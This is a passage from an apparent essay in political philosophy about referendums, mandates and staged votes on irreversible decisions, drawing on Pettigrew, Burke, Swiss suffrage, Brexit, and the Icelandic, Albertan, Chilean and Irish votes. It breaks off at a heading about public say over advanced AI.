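People also become attached to whatever a decision brings into their lives. In an example that Pettigrew adapts from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of developing aggressive cancer at about forty. Waiting three months would remove that risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and be glad she had that child rather than another, but this is a terrible reason not to wait. Someone whose grandparents met in a refugee camp may be glad that history went as it did and still think the war was a disaster. Islanders who marry mainlanders will be glad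 of the bridge partly because of this kind of attachment.

Regret can mislead us too. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so far that she will wish she hadn't, but if she doesn't, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. Similarly, a country that introduces universal schooling might educate its citizens well enough that they come to think its schools are poor. So even when most people regret a decision, as most Britons now regret leaving the EU, they might not have been happier with the alternative.

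Later approval may not even reflect a change of values. In Sunstein's example, Thomas will be happy with his decision whether his doctor steers him towards an operation or away from it. A critic quoted in Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* replies that it is a mistake to think the nudge changes what Thomas prefers. The doctor may only have directed his attention to the benefits. Some islanders may always have cared about both quiet and company, and the bridge would remind them of company every day.

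### Weighing present and future values

A cautious version of the test would require approval both before and after the decision. The bridge fails this test because 600 people oppose it today. However, Pettigrew (2023) shows in *Nudging for changing selves* that this test can approve bad choices. Suppose someone now values becoming a parent at 128 and remaining childless at 120. As a parent, they would value parenthood at only 12 and childlessness at 8. Parenthood passes the test because they prefer it at both times, but having a child would take them from a life they value highly to one they hardly value.

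Pettigrew's own solution treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for all of them. An option's value is a weighted average of the values given to it by the selves who live through it. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight, parenthood is worth 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99. Staying childless would not change the person's values, so it is still worth 120 and is the better choice.

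To apply this to the island, suppose that nobody moves in or out and the 400 supporters stay happy with the bridge. Then 300 opponents must change their minds to bring support to 700. Suppose each of them rates life without the bridge at 10, now and later, and rates life with it at 4 now but would rate it at 20 after ten years. If present values get three quarters of the weight, life with the bridge is worth 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 20 = 8 to them. That is less than 10, so they should vote no, and the bridge loses by 600 to 400. If present and future values get equal weight, life with the bridge is worth 12, so they should vote yes, and it wins by 700 to 300.

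The result therefore depends on the weights, and Pettigrew's theory gives people a lot of freedom to choose them. He thinks we owe some weight to every self whose values are not morally abhorrent, and perhaps more to those the decision affects most or to past selves who made sacrifices for us. We may give less weight to future selves whose values seem alien. This is useful when a change would turn people into fanatical supporters of it, because their greater enthusiasm would count for less. The calculation also requires ratings made at different times to share a scale, so that a 20 in ten years means twice as much as a 10 today, and it is hard to know whether they do.

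In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), Pettigrew compares weighing the values of one's different selves with politics, where people may vote against their narrow interests because they care about others. An individual voter can think this way about her own future. But 300 islanders would dislike the bridge for the rest of their lives, and they have no future selves whose approval could make up for it, since the approval would come from their neighbours.

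It would be worse if a government did the weighing and then told citizens what they would come to want. Pettigrew objects to governments steering people towards ends they would not have set for themselves, and compares this to party propaganda in schools. He would allow a nudge into a transformative choice only if people, using their own weights, would accept it both before and after the change. He admits this is hard to find out. A referendum avoids part of the problem because voters make the decision themselves, but the winning side still shapes what the losers and their children will want.

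### Reasons that hold either way

Some reasons would persuade people both before and after the change. Suppose several islanders die every winter because storms stop the ferry and they can't reach a hospital. People who love isolation and people who love the mainland both want to survive a heart attack. Krishnamurthy's argument that democracy protects human rights is a reason of this kind, if citizens care about those rights before and after the transition.

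Reasons like these don't depend on guessing how people will change, so they are the best ones to offer a divided electorate. They may still fail to settle the vote. The 600 opponents may know about the storms and think isolation is worth the risk. If both electorates care about safety and quiet but rank them differently, we still have to choose between their values. And if the bridge offers only easier shopping, there may be no shared reason to build it.

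We could also ask which values people would like to have. Pettigrew gives the example of Giang, who values seriousness but wishes he valued it a little less. This gives him a reason to spend more time with a friend who is better at joking. If many islanders wished they were less wary of strangers, they would have a similar reason to build the bridge. But the decision can also change these wishes. Pettigrew also sees no reason why they should always take priority, since Giang could resolve the conflict by accepting his seriousness.

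### Learning and getting used to it

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they must be sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. Islanders could form such preferences whether or not the bridge is built. People without a bridge may stop wanting careers that the island can't offer, and people with one may stop minding the traffic because they can't get rid of it.

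All values have causes, so we can't reject a preference just because circumstances shaped it. Many liberals ask whether people still endorse their values after thinking about how they came to hold them. Pettigrew points out that this test excludes very little, because someone the government had nudged into parenthood would probably endorse parenthood wholeheartedly.

The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a more useful test for governments, arguing that people's acceptance of a power does not justify it if that power produced the acceptance by coercion. If a regime closes the newspapers and teaches children that its leader is never wrong, their approval as adults is almost no evidence in its favour. Approval is better evidence if people could have come to disapprove and said so. People don't always come to like a change they have lived with. The United States, for example, banned alcohol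 nationally in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933.

Sometimes people come to approve of a change because they have learned something. Fuerstein's *Democratic Experiments* notes that the US Supreme Court's 1954 decision against segregated schools met massive opposition, which faded only over many years. Support for same-sex marriage also became broad after a series of legal victories. Following the philosopher John Dewey, Fuerstein treats such changes as experiments in which people test moral beliefs by acting on them. Institutions shape who meets whom, and therefore whose concerns people learn to feel. If so, argument alone could not have persuaded many opponents before the change.

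He also discusses Elizabeth Anderson's work on the abolition of slavery in the British Empire. Many people had assumed that freed slaves would work only enough to survive. Emancipation showed this was false and undermined the racist beliefs behind that assumption.

This helps us tell learning from getting used to something, though not in every case. If the islanders opposed the bridge because they expected a crime wave, and none came, their later approval corrects a mistake. If they opposed it because they loved isolation and later stopped caring about it, they have not corrected anything. They might say the bridge taught them what they had been missing, but islanders who never built one could say the same about the quiet life.

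### Men voting on votes for women

On 1 February 1959, Swiss men voted on whether to let women vote in federal elections and referendums. They rejected the proposal by 654,939 votes to 323,727, or about 67% to 33%, according to the Swiss Parliament. Le News' *Swiss women granted right to vote 50 years ago* (2021) reports that only Geneva (60%), Neuchâtel (52%) and Vaud (51%) had majorities in favour. These three cantons then let women vote on cantonal matters.

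In 1968 the Swiss government considered signing the European Convention on Human Rights without accepting its clause on women's political rights. Women's associations protested, and the government organized a second referendum on women's suffrage. On 7 February 1971, 65.7% of the men who voted said yes, according to the Library of Congress' *50 Years of Women's Suffrage in Switzerland* (2021). That October, voters elected eleven women to the federal parliament.

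Only men voted in both referendums, so women's votes cannot explain the swing. Younger men had replaced some of the older ones, but probably not enough to explain it either. Suppose that 15% of those who voted in 1959 had died by 1971, all of them no voters, and that a quarter of the voters in 1971 were new and all voted yes. If everyone else had voted as before, the yes vote would still have reached only about 54%. These proportions are guesses, and turnout may have mattered too, but many men must have changed their minds. They had been able to see women vote in several cantons for years.

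Once women could vote, support for women's suffrage among voters could rise without anyone changing their mind. If 66% of men and 90% of women were in favour, and there were equal numbers of each, it would rise from 66% to 78%.

The island could also reach 70% approval without any of the original voters changing their minds. Suppose 1,000 people who like the bridge move in. Then 1,400 of the 2,000 voters are glad of it, although all 600 original opponents still object. Or suppose 300 opponents come round and the other 300 move away in disgust. Everyone who remains then approves. To know what later approval means, we have to know whether the opponents came round, were outnumbered by newcomers or left because of the decision.

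Swiss women had always had to obey laws made by men, and only men could decide whether that would change. If as many women as men had voted in 1959, about 67% of the women would have had to vote yes to overturn the result. They might well have, since most women who took part in unofficial polls in Geneva and Basel in the 1950s wanted the vote. Other women campaigned against women's suffrage. One could call their opposition an adaptive preference, formed in a country that gave women little part in politics, but many of the men who voted no had grown up in the same country and adapted to it too.

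Rousseau's puzzle also applies to the choice of electorate. Leaving the decision on women's suffrage to men assumed that women were not entitled to a say, and including women would have assumed the opposite. A vote could not settle the question, because someone first had to decide who would take part. The better argument for women's suffrage, which did not depend on either electorate's approval, was that women lived under the same laws as men and so had the same claim to help make them.

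On that view, Swiss men had the legal power to change the constitution in 1971 but had never had the right to refuse women the vote. In the canton of Appenzell Inner Rhodes, only men could vote on cantonal matters until 1990, and a majority of them kept refusing to include women. The Federal Court then overruled that majority and forced the canton to give women full voting rights, according to Swissinfo's *This Day in History*.

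## Can winning an election take the place of a referendum?

Switzerland's constitution required a referendum before women could vote in federal elections, but elected politicians often make major decisions without one. Britain joined the European Community (now the EU) in 1973 after votes in Parliament alone. A government that does this may claim a mandate if it promised the policy before the election. Or it may argue that voters chose their representatives to use their own judgment, even on questions nobody raised during the campaign.

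### What voters tell a government by electing it

In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to renew the charter of the Bank of the United States. The bank became the main issue in that year's election, and when Jackson won, even some of his opponents privately thought that voters had more or less ratified his policy. Woodrow Wilson went further in 1908, arguing that the president has "the only national voice" because members of Congress answer only to their own districts and states.

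In *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1988) called the presidential mandate a myth. He agrees that the winner of an election gains the legal authority of the office and that more voters preferred the winner than any other candidate. But presidents who claim a mandate also assume that most voters chose them for their policies and want those policies carried out, and they conclude that Congress should give way when it disagrees. Dahl thinks they rarely have evidence for that assumption, so the conclusion lacks support.

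The political scientist Stanley Kelley studied two landslides, Lyndon Johnson's in 1964 and Richard Nixon's in 1972. Some of the winners' main policies had the support of large majorities of the voters who cared about them. But no more than 21% of people surveyed named any one of those policies as a reason to like the candidate or his party. In 1980 Ronald Reagan's running mate claimed a mandate for peace, prosperity, hope and several other things. Reagan had won just under 51% of the vote, and many of his voters mainly wanted to get rid of Jimmy Carter.

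A voter can want a policy without mentioning it in a survey, so the 21% does not show that most people opposed what Johnson or Nixon did. Kelley thought that good surveys could establish why people voted as they did. Dahl objected that the analysis takes years, while presidents claim their mandates within days. Pollsters are faster now, but if we need a poll to find out whether the public wants a policy, the election result itself provides little evidence that it does.

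Dahl argues that an election gives the winner the "legitimate authority, right, and opportunity" to try to get a policy adopted by constitutional means. Members of Congress win the same right, so a president who wants to make a permanent change still has to persuade them. A British prime minister with a reliable majority in Parliament has far fewer people to persuade. That majority can be won with less than half the vote, as Boris Johnson's was in 2019 with about 44%.

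### A majority for the party and against its policies

Even a party that wins most of the votes may not have majority support for anything it promised. Suppose parties X and Y disagree on three issues, and each person votes for the party they agree with on at least two. The table shows which party each group agrees with on each issue.

| Group | Share of voters | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Votes for |
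|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | X | X | Y | X |
| B | 20% | X | Y | X | X |
| C | 20% | Y | X | X | X |
| D | 20% | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| E | 20% | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Majority | | Y, 60% | Y, 60% | Y, 60% | X, 60% |

X wins with 60% of the vote, although on each issue 60% of voters disagree with it. On issue 1, for example, only groups A and B take its side. According to Drutman's *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies*, Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt came up with this paradox in 1976 and named it after Moisei Ostrogorski, an early critic of political parties. Ostrogorski had warned of the mischief that results "when issues are mixed together in a single contest".

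A result this extreme should be rare. According to *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox*, its probability stays below 2% in a large electorate with three issues and is nearly zero with four. The example also assumes that voters care equally about every issue. If group A cared more about issue 3 than about the other two together, it would vote for Y, and X would lose.

A government that claims a mandate for one irreversible decision can easily lack a majority for that decision. Suppose a party wins 55% of the vote after promising to build a dam, but a fifth of its voters oppose the dam, as do nine tenths of all other voters. The dam then has the support of 48.5% of voters (44% who voted for the party and 4.5% who didn't), and would lose a referendum. This requires only that some of the party's voters care more about its other promises.

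Holding a separate referendum on every issue can also go wrong, because Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker show that separate votes can produce a combination that no voter chose. Suppose a third of voters want lower taxes and more money for hospitals, and accept more borrowing to pay for them. Another third want lower taxes and less borrowing, and accept that hospitals will get no more money. The rest want less borrowing and more money for hospitals, and accept higher taxes. In three referendums, lower taxes, less borrowing and more money for hospitals would each win by two to one, and the government would have to work out how to do all three. This is a good reason to leave budgets to a party that has to make its promises fit together, but a dam is easier to vote on by itself.

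### Burke and the voters of Bristol

In November 1774 Bristol elected two members of Parliament. One thought that MPs should obey their constituents' instructions. The other, Edmund Burke, disagreed in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. He argued that an MP owes his voters his judgment as well as his hard work, and betrays them if he gives up that judgment to please them. He accepted that their wishes should have "great weight", but he thought that making laws requires reasoning, and that people three hundred miles from Parliament should not settle a question before hearing the arguments. He also thought that an MP should serve the interest of the whole nation, even when it conflicted with Bristol's.

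Burke's view works better than a mandate for unforeseen questions. Voters cannot have approved a policy that no party had proposed. A government with only the authority its programme gave it could do nothing about a new disease or a failing bank, unless it pretended that some vague promise covered it. Burke's representatives can act because voters chose them to judge whatever comes up, and they can change their minds when they learn something. Dahl cites a related argument by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, that representatives who had to follow instructions could not make the compromises that legislation usually requires.

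However, Burke assumes that MPs will understand a question better after debating it than voters did before, which may not be true of a question without precedent. Ahissar, in *Epistemic Perspectives on Democratic Participation, Freedom and Empowerment*, finds that electing representatives leads to better decisions than direct voting when one option is right for everyone and voters know little. But when the right option depends on each voter's own interests or values, direct voting tends to do better, even if voters are only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. A choice that will transform a society usually involves both kinds of question.

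Voters who dislike a representative's judgment can remove him at the next election. By 1780 Burke had upset so many people in Bristol that he could not have won there again, so he withdrew. His patron, Lord Rockingham, then gave him a safe seat, and he stayed in Parliament until 1794. Even if he had been forced out of Parliament, that would not have reversed anything he had voted for.

### Lending power and giving it away

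Locke set a limit on what representatives may decide. In section 141 of the *Second Treatise*, he wrote that a legislature "cannot transfer the power of making laws to any other hands" because the people gave it the power "to make laws, and not to make legislators". Similarly, if you authorize a friend to manage your bank account while you are abroad, she may pay your bills, but she may not hand the account over to a stranger.

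In *Europe and the Sovereignty of the People*, Bogdanor (2016) argues that British MPs have the authority to legislate but need a referendum to transfer their powers to the EU or to a devolved parliament. Parliament partly accepted this in 2011, when it passed an act requiring a referendum before many further transfers of power to the EU. While MPs were considering the bill, Gordon noted in *The EU Bill is flawed but it could open up other options* that it would not cover every transfer, but found its breadth striking.

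Locke's rule is not a very good guide to which decisions are irreversible. A parliament that approves a nuclear power station keeps all its lawmaking power, but its successors inherit the waste. A parliament that lets an international body make some of its laws may be able to take that power back, as Britain's did when it left the EU, in which case it has arguably only lent the power.

Trueblood (2024), in *Referendums as Representative Democracy*, argues that there are no decisions only voters can make. Even after a referendum, representatives have to turn the result into laws and treaties, so voters and representatives always make the decision together. Trueblood still sees good reasons to hold a referendum, for example if the result will be hard to change, if the question is divisive, or if it comes up between elections. These reasons apply to decisions about nuclear waste as well as treaties.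 But a parliament that ignored them might only be acting unwisely, whereas one that broke Locke's rule would be exceeding its authority.

### Joining first and voting later

All three main British parties favoured joining the European Community at the 1970 election. Bogdanor points out that this left voters who opposed joining with no good way to say so. Edward Heath's Conservatives won after promising only to negotiate. Heath had said Britain should join only with the "full-hearted consent" of Parliament and the people. In October 1971 the House of Commons approved entry by a majority of 112, with the help of 69 Labour MPs.

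Labour began calling for a referendum in 1972. It then won both elections of 1974 after promising to renegotiate the terms of EEC membership and let the public decide whether to stay (Miller, 2015, *The 1974-75 UK Renegotiation of EEC Membership and Referendum*).

In March 1975 Edward Short, the minister presenting the plan for a referendum, told MPs that Heath's government had never had a mandate to join the European Community. According to Hansard (1975), the official record of parliamentary debates, he said that a general election could not settle the question of membership because it was "an issue within the parties, not between them". He also argued that a new parliament can normally reverse an old one's mistakes, but that membership could become "almost irreversible" because the longer Britain stayed in, the harder it would be to find another way to live.

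John Mackintosh, a Labour MP who supported membership of the European Community, opposed the referendum. Hansard records his reply that most of the important things governments do are reactions to new situations rather than promises they made at an election. He said the governments that had tried to join in the 1960s had no mandate either. This was an exaggeration, because Labour's 1966 manifesto, as Miller notes, had made membership an aim, subject to conditions.

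Mackintosh also pointed out that Parliament had given up its power over India's 400 million people without a referendum. The comparison seems weak because Indians had never given Parliament the right to rule them, so it was giving up a power that was not rightfully its own. When Britain joined the Community, Parliament let others make laws for the voters who had elected it, which is much closer to what Locke had in mind.

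On 5 June 1975, on a turnout of 64%, 17,378,581 people voted to stay in the European Community. City AM's *The first Europe referendum proved that the people don’t always know better* gives their share as 67.2%. The result gave the government clear authority to stay, but it did not authorize Britain's entry, which had happened more than two years earlier. Short had advised against asking whether Britain should "be in" the Community, because the words might suggest that voters could still choose whether to join.

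The 1975 referendum also let voters judge European Community membership apart from everything else a government does, which no election had done. At the 1974 elections, a Conservative who wanted to leave had to help elect a Labour government to get a say. By 1975 voters had also lived with membership for a while. In September 1973, 31% of people thought it was a good thing and 34% a bad thing. By May 1975, 47% thought it was good and 21% bad. Experience or the new terms may have persuaded them. Bogdanor thinks the result owed more to fear of leaving during an economic crisis and to trust in the well-known politicians who wanted to stay.

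Miller quotes the pollster Peter Kellner, who said the decision to hold the referendum was "wholly to do with holding the Labour Party together". Kellner may well be right, but a government can hold a fair vote for a selfish reason.

### Blame, bargaining and second thoughts

Mackintosh worried that a referendum would leave nobody to blame. If the public voted to leave, ministers would have to carry out a policy they thought was wrong, and if it failed, they could tell voters at the next election that it was not their fault. *Referendums, Initiatives, and Voters' Accountability* examines the objection, which Offe also raised against the Brexit referendum, that voters do not have to answer for what they decide. Voters do not have to answer for their choices in an election either, but they are choosing someone who will have to answer to them.

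Voters can remove a government whose decisions they dislike, but this advantage is smaller when a decision is hard to undo. Heath lost power fourteen months after Britain joined the European Community, and Britain remained a member. If a decision's effects take twenty years to appear, the people who made it may have retired before voters can judge the results.

Elected governments are much better at bargaining than electorates. During the renegotiation, the foreign secretary, James Callaghan, chose to seek changes in the Community's policies rather than its treaties. This reassured the other eight members and made agreement easier. An electorate could not have made that concession halfway through the talks.

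But party leaders also bargain with their own MPs, and the result may not reflect anyone's judgment. Parliament voted for entry in 1971, but the majority later fell to 8 in a vote on the bill to put entry into effect. Mackintosh said that, as far as he knew, nobody in the original majority had changed his mind. He admitted that he and many others had followed the party line "against our convictions" rather than using their own judgment, as Burke recommended. During the referendum, Harold Wilson, the prime minister, let cabinet members campaign on either side, and seven of the 23 opposed staying in. The referendum may have left politicians freer to say what they thought than Parliament had.

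Parliament can also change its mind more easily than an electorate can, because it can repeal its own acts whenever a majority wants to. Legally, it could overturn a referendum result too, but Democratic Audit's *The EU referendum and some paradoxes of democratic legitimacy* asks how MPs could do so without badly damaging people's trust in democracy. Labour's 1983 manifesto nevertheless promised to take Britain out of the Community without another referendum, only eight years after two thirds of voters had chosen to stay. Labour lost that election, and Britain left only after a second referendum.

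Politicians would find it easier to change their minds about a decision they made without a referendum. This may matter a great deal, but only until the decision becomes irreversible. For example, if engineers building a dam find a fault in the rock, a government that approved the dam on its own judgment can stop work, and most people would think that sensible. If the government had won a referendum on the dam, it might feel that it had to finish it.

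## Does it help to vote in stages or on finished terms?

A government that had promised a second vote on its dam could tell the public about the fault in the rock and let voters decide whether to go on.

Voters can decide on a principle before the terms exist, as Britain did in 2016. They can instead vote on a finished text, or vote twice, first on whether to begin and later on whether to accept the result. Campaigners later sought a confirming vote on Brexit, but the government had told voters that the 2016 vote would settle the matter.

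| Vote | What voters decided | Result | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, September 1972 | Accept a signed treaty to join the European Community? | 53.5% no | 79% |
| Norway, November 1994 | Accept a signed treaty to join the EU? | 52.2% no | 89% |
| Ireland, May 2018 | Replace the constitutional ban on abortion? | 66.4% yes | 64% |
| Chile, October 2020 | Write a new constitution? | 78% yes | 51% |
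| Chile, September 2022 | Accept the first draft? | 62% no | 86% |
| Chile, December 2023 | Accept the second draft? | 56% no | 84% |
| Iceland, August 2026 | Resume talks on joining the EU? | 52.8% no | 82.5% |
| Alberta, October 2026 | Stay in Canada, or start the process for a binding vote on separation? | 74.9% stay | 70.4% |

### Norway's two treaties

Norway's government signed an accession treaty before each of its referendums, so a yes vote would have authorized a specific set of terms. When the fisheries minister resigned over the fishing terms in 1972, voters could read the terms he objected to. Britain held the Brexit referendum before negotiating exit terms, so no minister could have resigned over them before the vote.

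A no vote is harder to interpret, since voters may dislike the particular text or may reject any text. Danish voters narrowly rejected the EU's Maastricht Treaty in 1992, with 50.7% against. The government then negotiated exemptions from parts of it, including the common currency, and 56.7% voted yes the next year. Norwegian voters rejected a second membership treaty 22 years after the first, by only a slightly smaller margin, which suggests that many objected to membership itself.

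Whoever writes the text also has a lot of power. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 how a proposer can exploit a take-it-or-leave-it vote. Suppose policies lie on a scale from 0 to 10, the present policy is at 0, and the voter in the middle wants 5. She will vote for a proposal at 9, because 9 is closer to 5 than 0 is. A government that wants 9 can therefore get it, even though a majority would prefer 5.

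A finished treaty also doesn't determine what happens after a country joins. Two thirds of Estonian voters approved EU membership in 2003, and the treaty committed Estonia to adopting the euro eventually. In 2011, its first year in the euro, Estonia agreed to help guarantee loans to other troubled euro countries through a fund that nobody had planned in 2003.

### Refusing to begin

Iceland applied to join the EU in 2009, after a financial crisis, and a new government suspended the talks in 2013. The coalition elected in 2024 wanted to resume them in two steps. KiprInform's *Iceland’s parliament backs August 29 referendum on EU accession talks* (2026) explains that voters would first decide whether to negotiate and then vote on the final terms. The first vote was advisory, according to the National Electoral Commission's *Public referendum 29 August 2026* (2026).

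The proposal lost by 118,047 votes to 105,338. Xinhua's *Icelanders vote against resuming EU accession talks* (2026) reports that turnout was the highest in any Icelandic election since April 2009. The prime minister, Kristrún Frostadóttir, had campaigned for a yes vote but said there would be no talks during her government's term.

A voter can have good reason to oppose negotiating terms, even if a second vote would let the country reject them, when she doesn't trust how that vote would go. Suppose she thinks good and bad terms are equally likely. Joining on good terms is worth 10 to her, joining on bad terms is worth −20, and the negotiations themselves are worth −1. If the country would certainly reject bad terms, starting talks is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, so she should vote yes. If the country would accept bad terms with probability s, starting talks is worth 4 − 10s, so she should vote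 no once s is above 0.4.

Terms that are bad for one voter may be good for most others. Ford, Martin and Crellin (2026) report in *Iceland voters reject EU accession talks* that Reykjavik was the only area to vote yes and that 90% of the fishing industry opposed membership. A fisherman could reasonably fear that voters in the capital would later accept a treaty that gave up too much control of fishing. Other voters may have objected to sharing sovereignty on any terms, and would have had nothing to learn from negotiations.

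The promise of a second vote can also affect the terms. The EU seemed willing to compromise on fishing and farming, and a second vote would have given it a reason to offer Icelanders terms they would accept. When a member is leaving, a second vote may instead give negotiators who want it to stay a reason to offer bad terms, in the hope that voters reject them.

Euronews' *Iceland says 'no'* (2026) describes the result as effectively closing the door on membership, which seems too strong. One no voter told a reporter that Iceland could reconsider membership in 10, 15 or 20 years, and that it should join only with something like 70% support.

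Alberta's vote on 19 October looked similar but had a different second stage. Voters chose between remaining a province of Canada and beginning the legal process for a binding referendum on separation (Elections Alberta, *Referendum*). The result of this first vote was not binding. By the official count, 1,556,316 people voted to remain and 520,233 voted to start the process (Lavallee-Koenig, *Alberta referendum official results*, 2026). Turnout was the highest in a provincewide vote since at least 1975 (Farrell, *Final numbers in*, 2026).

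A second vote lets voters judge the terms only if someone has negotiated them first. Iceland's second vote would have been on a finished treaty, but Alberta's would have been on the principle of separation, because the Supreme Court's 1998 ruling on Quebec requires negotiations only after a clear vote to leave. Albertans could have voted twice before anyone settled how to divide the national debt or what would happen to Indigenous peoples' treaties with the Crown.

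The government seems to have chosen this design for legal and political reasons. In May a judge had thrown out a separatist petition for a direct vote because nobody had properly consulted Indigenous peoples. Half of Albertans found the government's indirect question confusing, according to the Angus Reid Institute's *Alberta Separation* (2026).

A vote that only begins a process might also attract people who want to protest without consequences, but the polling evidence for this is weak. In August, Angus Reid Institute's *Alberta vote* (2026) found that 33% would vote to start the process and 30% would vote to leave in a simple stay-or-leave referendum, a gap within the margin of error. But 41% of those who would vote to leave said they mainly wanted to send Ottawa a message, so some people would use even a direct vote as a protest.

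Voting in stages can stop a change early, but it cannot make the losing side give up. After Albertans voted to stay in Canada, Premier Danielle Smith promised in a televised address to honour the mandate and hold no further referendum on separation while she is premier, according to CTV News' *‘I will honour this mandate’* (2026). Separatist leaders did not consider the matter settled. One of them, quoted in Cournoyer's *Albertans overwhelmingly vote to stay in Canada* (2026), called the vote "only the beginning" because the movement was now organized.

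### Chile's two drafts

After mass protests in 2019, Chile's main parties agreed to let voters decide whether to replace the constitution, which dated from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. In the first vote, in October 2020, 78% chose to replace it, and a similar share wanted a specially elected convention to write the new one.

Left-wing and independent members dominated the convention, which produced 388 articles on subjects from Indigenous justice systems to the rights of nature. In September 2022, 62% of voters rejected them. Voters then elected a new council with a right-wing majority, and in December 2023, 56% rejected its draft too. The old constitution, amended many times since the dictatorship, is still in force.

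These results resemble Kröger's dinner vote, in which most people want meat but most also reject whichever meat the cook serves. If Chile had held only the first referendum and then adopted the convention's text, it would have had a constitution that a large majority opposed. The convention's members may also have relied too much on public dislike of the old constitution, as Romer and Rosenthal's proposer might, and misjudged how much change voters would accept.

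Part of the swing came from a change in who voted. Voting was voluntary in 2020 and compulsory in 2022, and more people rejected the first draft than had voted at all in 2020. But about 5.9 million people had supported writing a new constitution, and only 4.9 million supported the draft, so new voters cannot account for the whole swing.

Chile's voters used their second vote as intended, but they did not get the new constitution that 78% had asked for. A confirming vote protects people from terms they dislike but doesn't help them agree on better ones. In Canada's Northwest Territories, a series of votes did lead to the change voters had asked for. In 1982, 56% voted to divide the territory, and ten years later 54% approved a boundary. Inuit voters then ratified a land agreement, and the new territory of Nunavut was created in 1999. Each vote settled something the previous one had left open,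 though the process took 17 years.

### Ninety-nine citizens in Ireland

Ireland's government prepared for its referendum on abortion with a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to study a question and make recommendations. Since 1983 the constitution had given a fetus a right to life equal to the mother's, which ruled out abortion in almost all cases. Over five weekends beginning in November 2016, a judge and 99 citizens heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners and women who had faced the decision of whether to have an abortion.

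In April 2017, 87% of the members who voted said the constitutional provision should not stay as it was. In a later ballot, 64% recommended allowing abortion for any reason, though they disagreed about the time limit. A parliamentary committee then examined the recommendations, and in March 2018 the government published the outline of a law that would allow abortion on request up to twelve weeks. In May, 66.4% of voters agreed to let parliament legislate.

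The twelve-week limit was not in the constitutional amendment, so parliament could legally have chosen another. But voters knew what the government intended, and parliament passed a similar law that December. This arrangement allowed later changes without making voters guess what their vote would mean, as Leave voters had to in 2016.

Irish opinion had been changing for years, and the assembly's members may have shared in that change, so the closeness of 64% and 66.4% does not show that the assembly persuaded anyone. In 2024 voters rejected two amendments, on family and care, by 68% and 74%, although both came from another citizens' assembly. The government had changed that assembly's recommended wording, which may have contributed to the defeats.

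An assembly can give 99 people time to study a question, but they can't learn from experience that nobody has had. Much experience was available on abortion, because more than 3,000 women with Irish addresses had abortions in England and Wales each year, and voters could see how legal abortion worked in neighbouring countries.

### Trying it first

A trial can give people experience that no text or assembly can. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) argues that introducing a new technology is an experiment on society, whether or not anyone calls it one. Some effects will surprise people however carefully they try to predict them. He starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980: people can still change a technology while it is new, but by the time they know what it will do, it may be too entrenched to change.

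Researchers who experiment on people normally need each person's informed consent. Van de Poel thinks this cannot work for technologies that affect a whole society, because it is hard to identify everyone at risk, one person's refusal would block a benefit to everyone else, and the information people need may not exist yet. The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger suggested that a representative group could consent on behalf of others. Van de Poel replies that requiring the group to be unanimous may again be too strict, and he doubts that a majority's approval is still informed consent.

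Van de Poel instead proposes sixteen conditions, adapted from the rules for medical research. Developers should first learn what they can by other means, such as laboratory tests, then start small, expand deliberately, monitor the effects, and be able and willing to stop. They should also avoid lock-in, where switching to an alternative becomes very hard. Democratically legitimized bodies should approve the experiment. Because a majority might sacrifice a few people for everyone else's benefit, he adds that participants should have a say in how the experiment runs and be able to withdraw. He also wants vulnerable people protected, risks and benefits shared fairly, and irreversible harm avoided or at least compensated.

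Stockholm's congestion charge came close to this model. Most residents opposed charging drivers to enter the city centre, but the city tried it from January to July 2006. Traffic across the zone's boundary fell by about a fifth. The charge ended on schedule, so when residents voted in September, they had lived both with and without it. About 53% of the city's valid votes were for bringing it back. Several surrounding towns held their own votes and mostly opposed the charge, but the national government reintroduced it.

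A congestion charge is unusually easy to test, because officials can switch off the cameras and it probably doesn't change anyone's deepest values. Smartphones are harder to test. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a blog that discusses van de Poel's proposal, asks why nobody insisted on years of trials before the iPhone went on sale, as they would for a cancer drug. Trials would have revealed some problems, but a trial with a thousand people in 2007 could not have shown what happens when nearly everyone has a smartphone. The right to withdraw also weakens as a technology spreads, because people who are free not to own a smartphone may still struggle to park a car or use a bank without one.

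Countries can also try part of a political change. Norway and Iceland have been in the EU's single market since 1994 without joining the EU, much as Ullmann-Margalit's couple might live together before marrying. Norwegian and Icelandic voters know what free movement and EU rules are like from experience, which reading a treaty could not have given them. They still haven't experienced sharing control of their fishing waters, one of their main worries. If people come to like a trial because it has changed what they want, their approval is no better evidence than the islanders' approval of their bridge.

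### When the first step settles the second

A second vote is useful only if voters can still say no. Suppose a tunnel would cost 100 and bring benefits worth 80. Voters who knew the full cost would reject it. But suppose the government tells them that approving a first stage, costing 40, commits them to nothing. They approve it and learn the full cost only afterwards. Finishing the tunnel would then cost another 60 and bring benefits worth 80, so they should vote to finish. Each vote may be sensible at the time, but the country ends up 20 worse off than if it had never started.

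Austrian voters could still refuse to open the Zwentendorf plant, but only by giving up everything the country had spent on it. A year's trial run would also have left them with nuclear waste, however they voted afterwards.

Sometimes nobody knows whether the first step is reversible. When the UK gave notice in March 2017 that it was leaving the EU, the treaty did not specify whether a country could withdraw its notice. Both sides in the Miller case had argued on the assumption that it could not. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2018 that the UK could do so at any time before it left, without the other members' consent. For the 20 months before that ruling, nobody could promise voters that a second referendum would let the UK stay.

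## What say has the public had over advanced AI?

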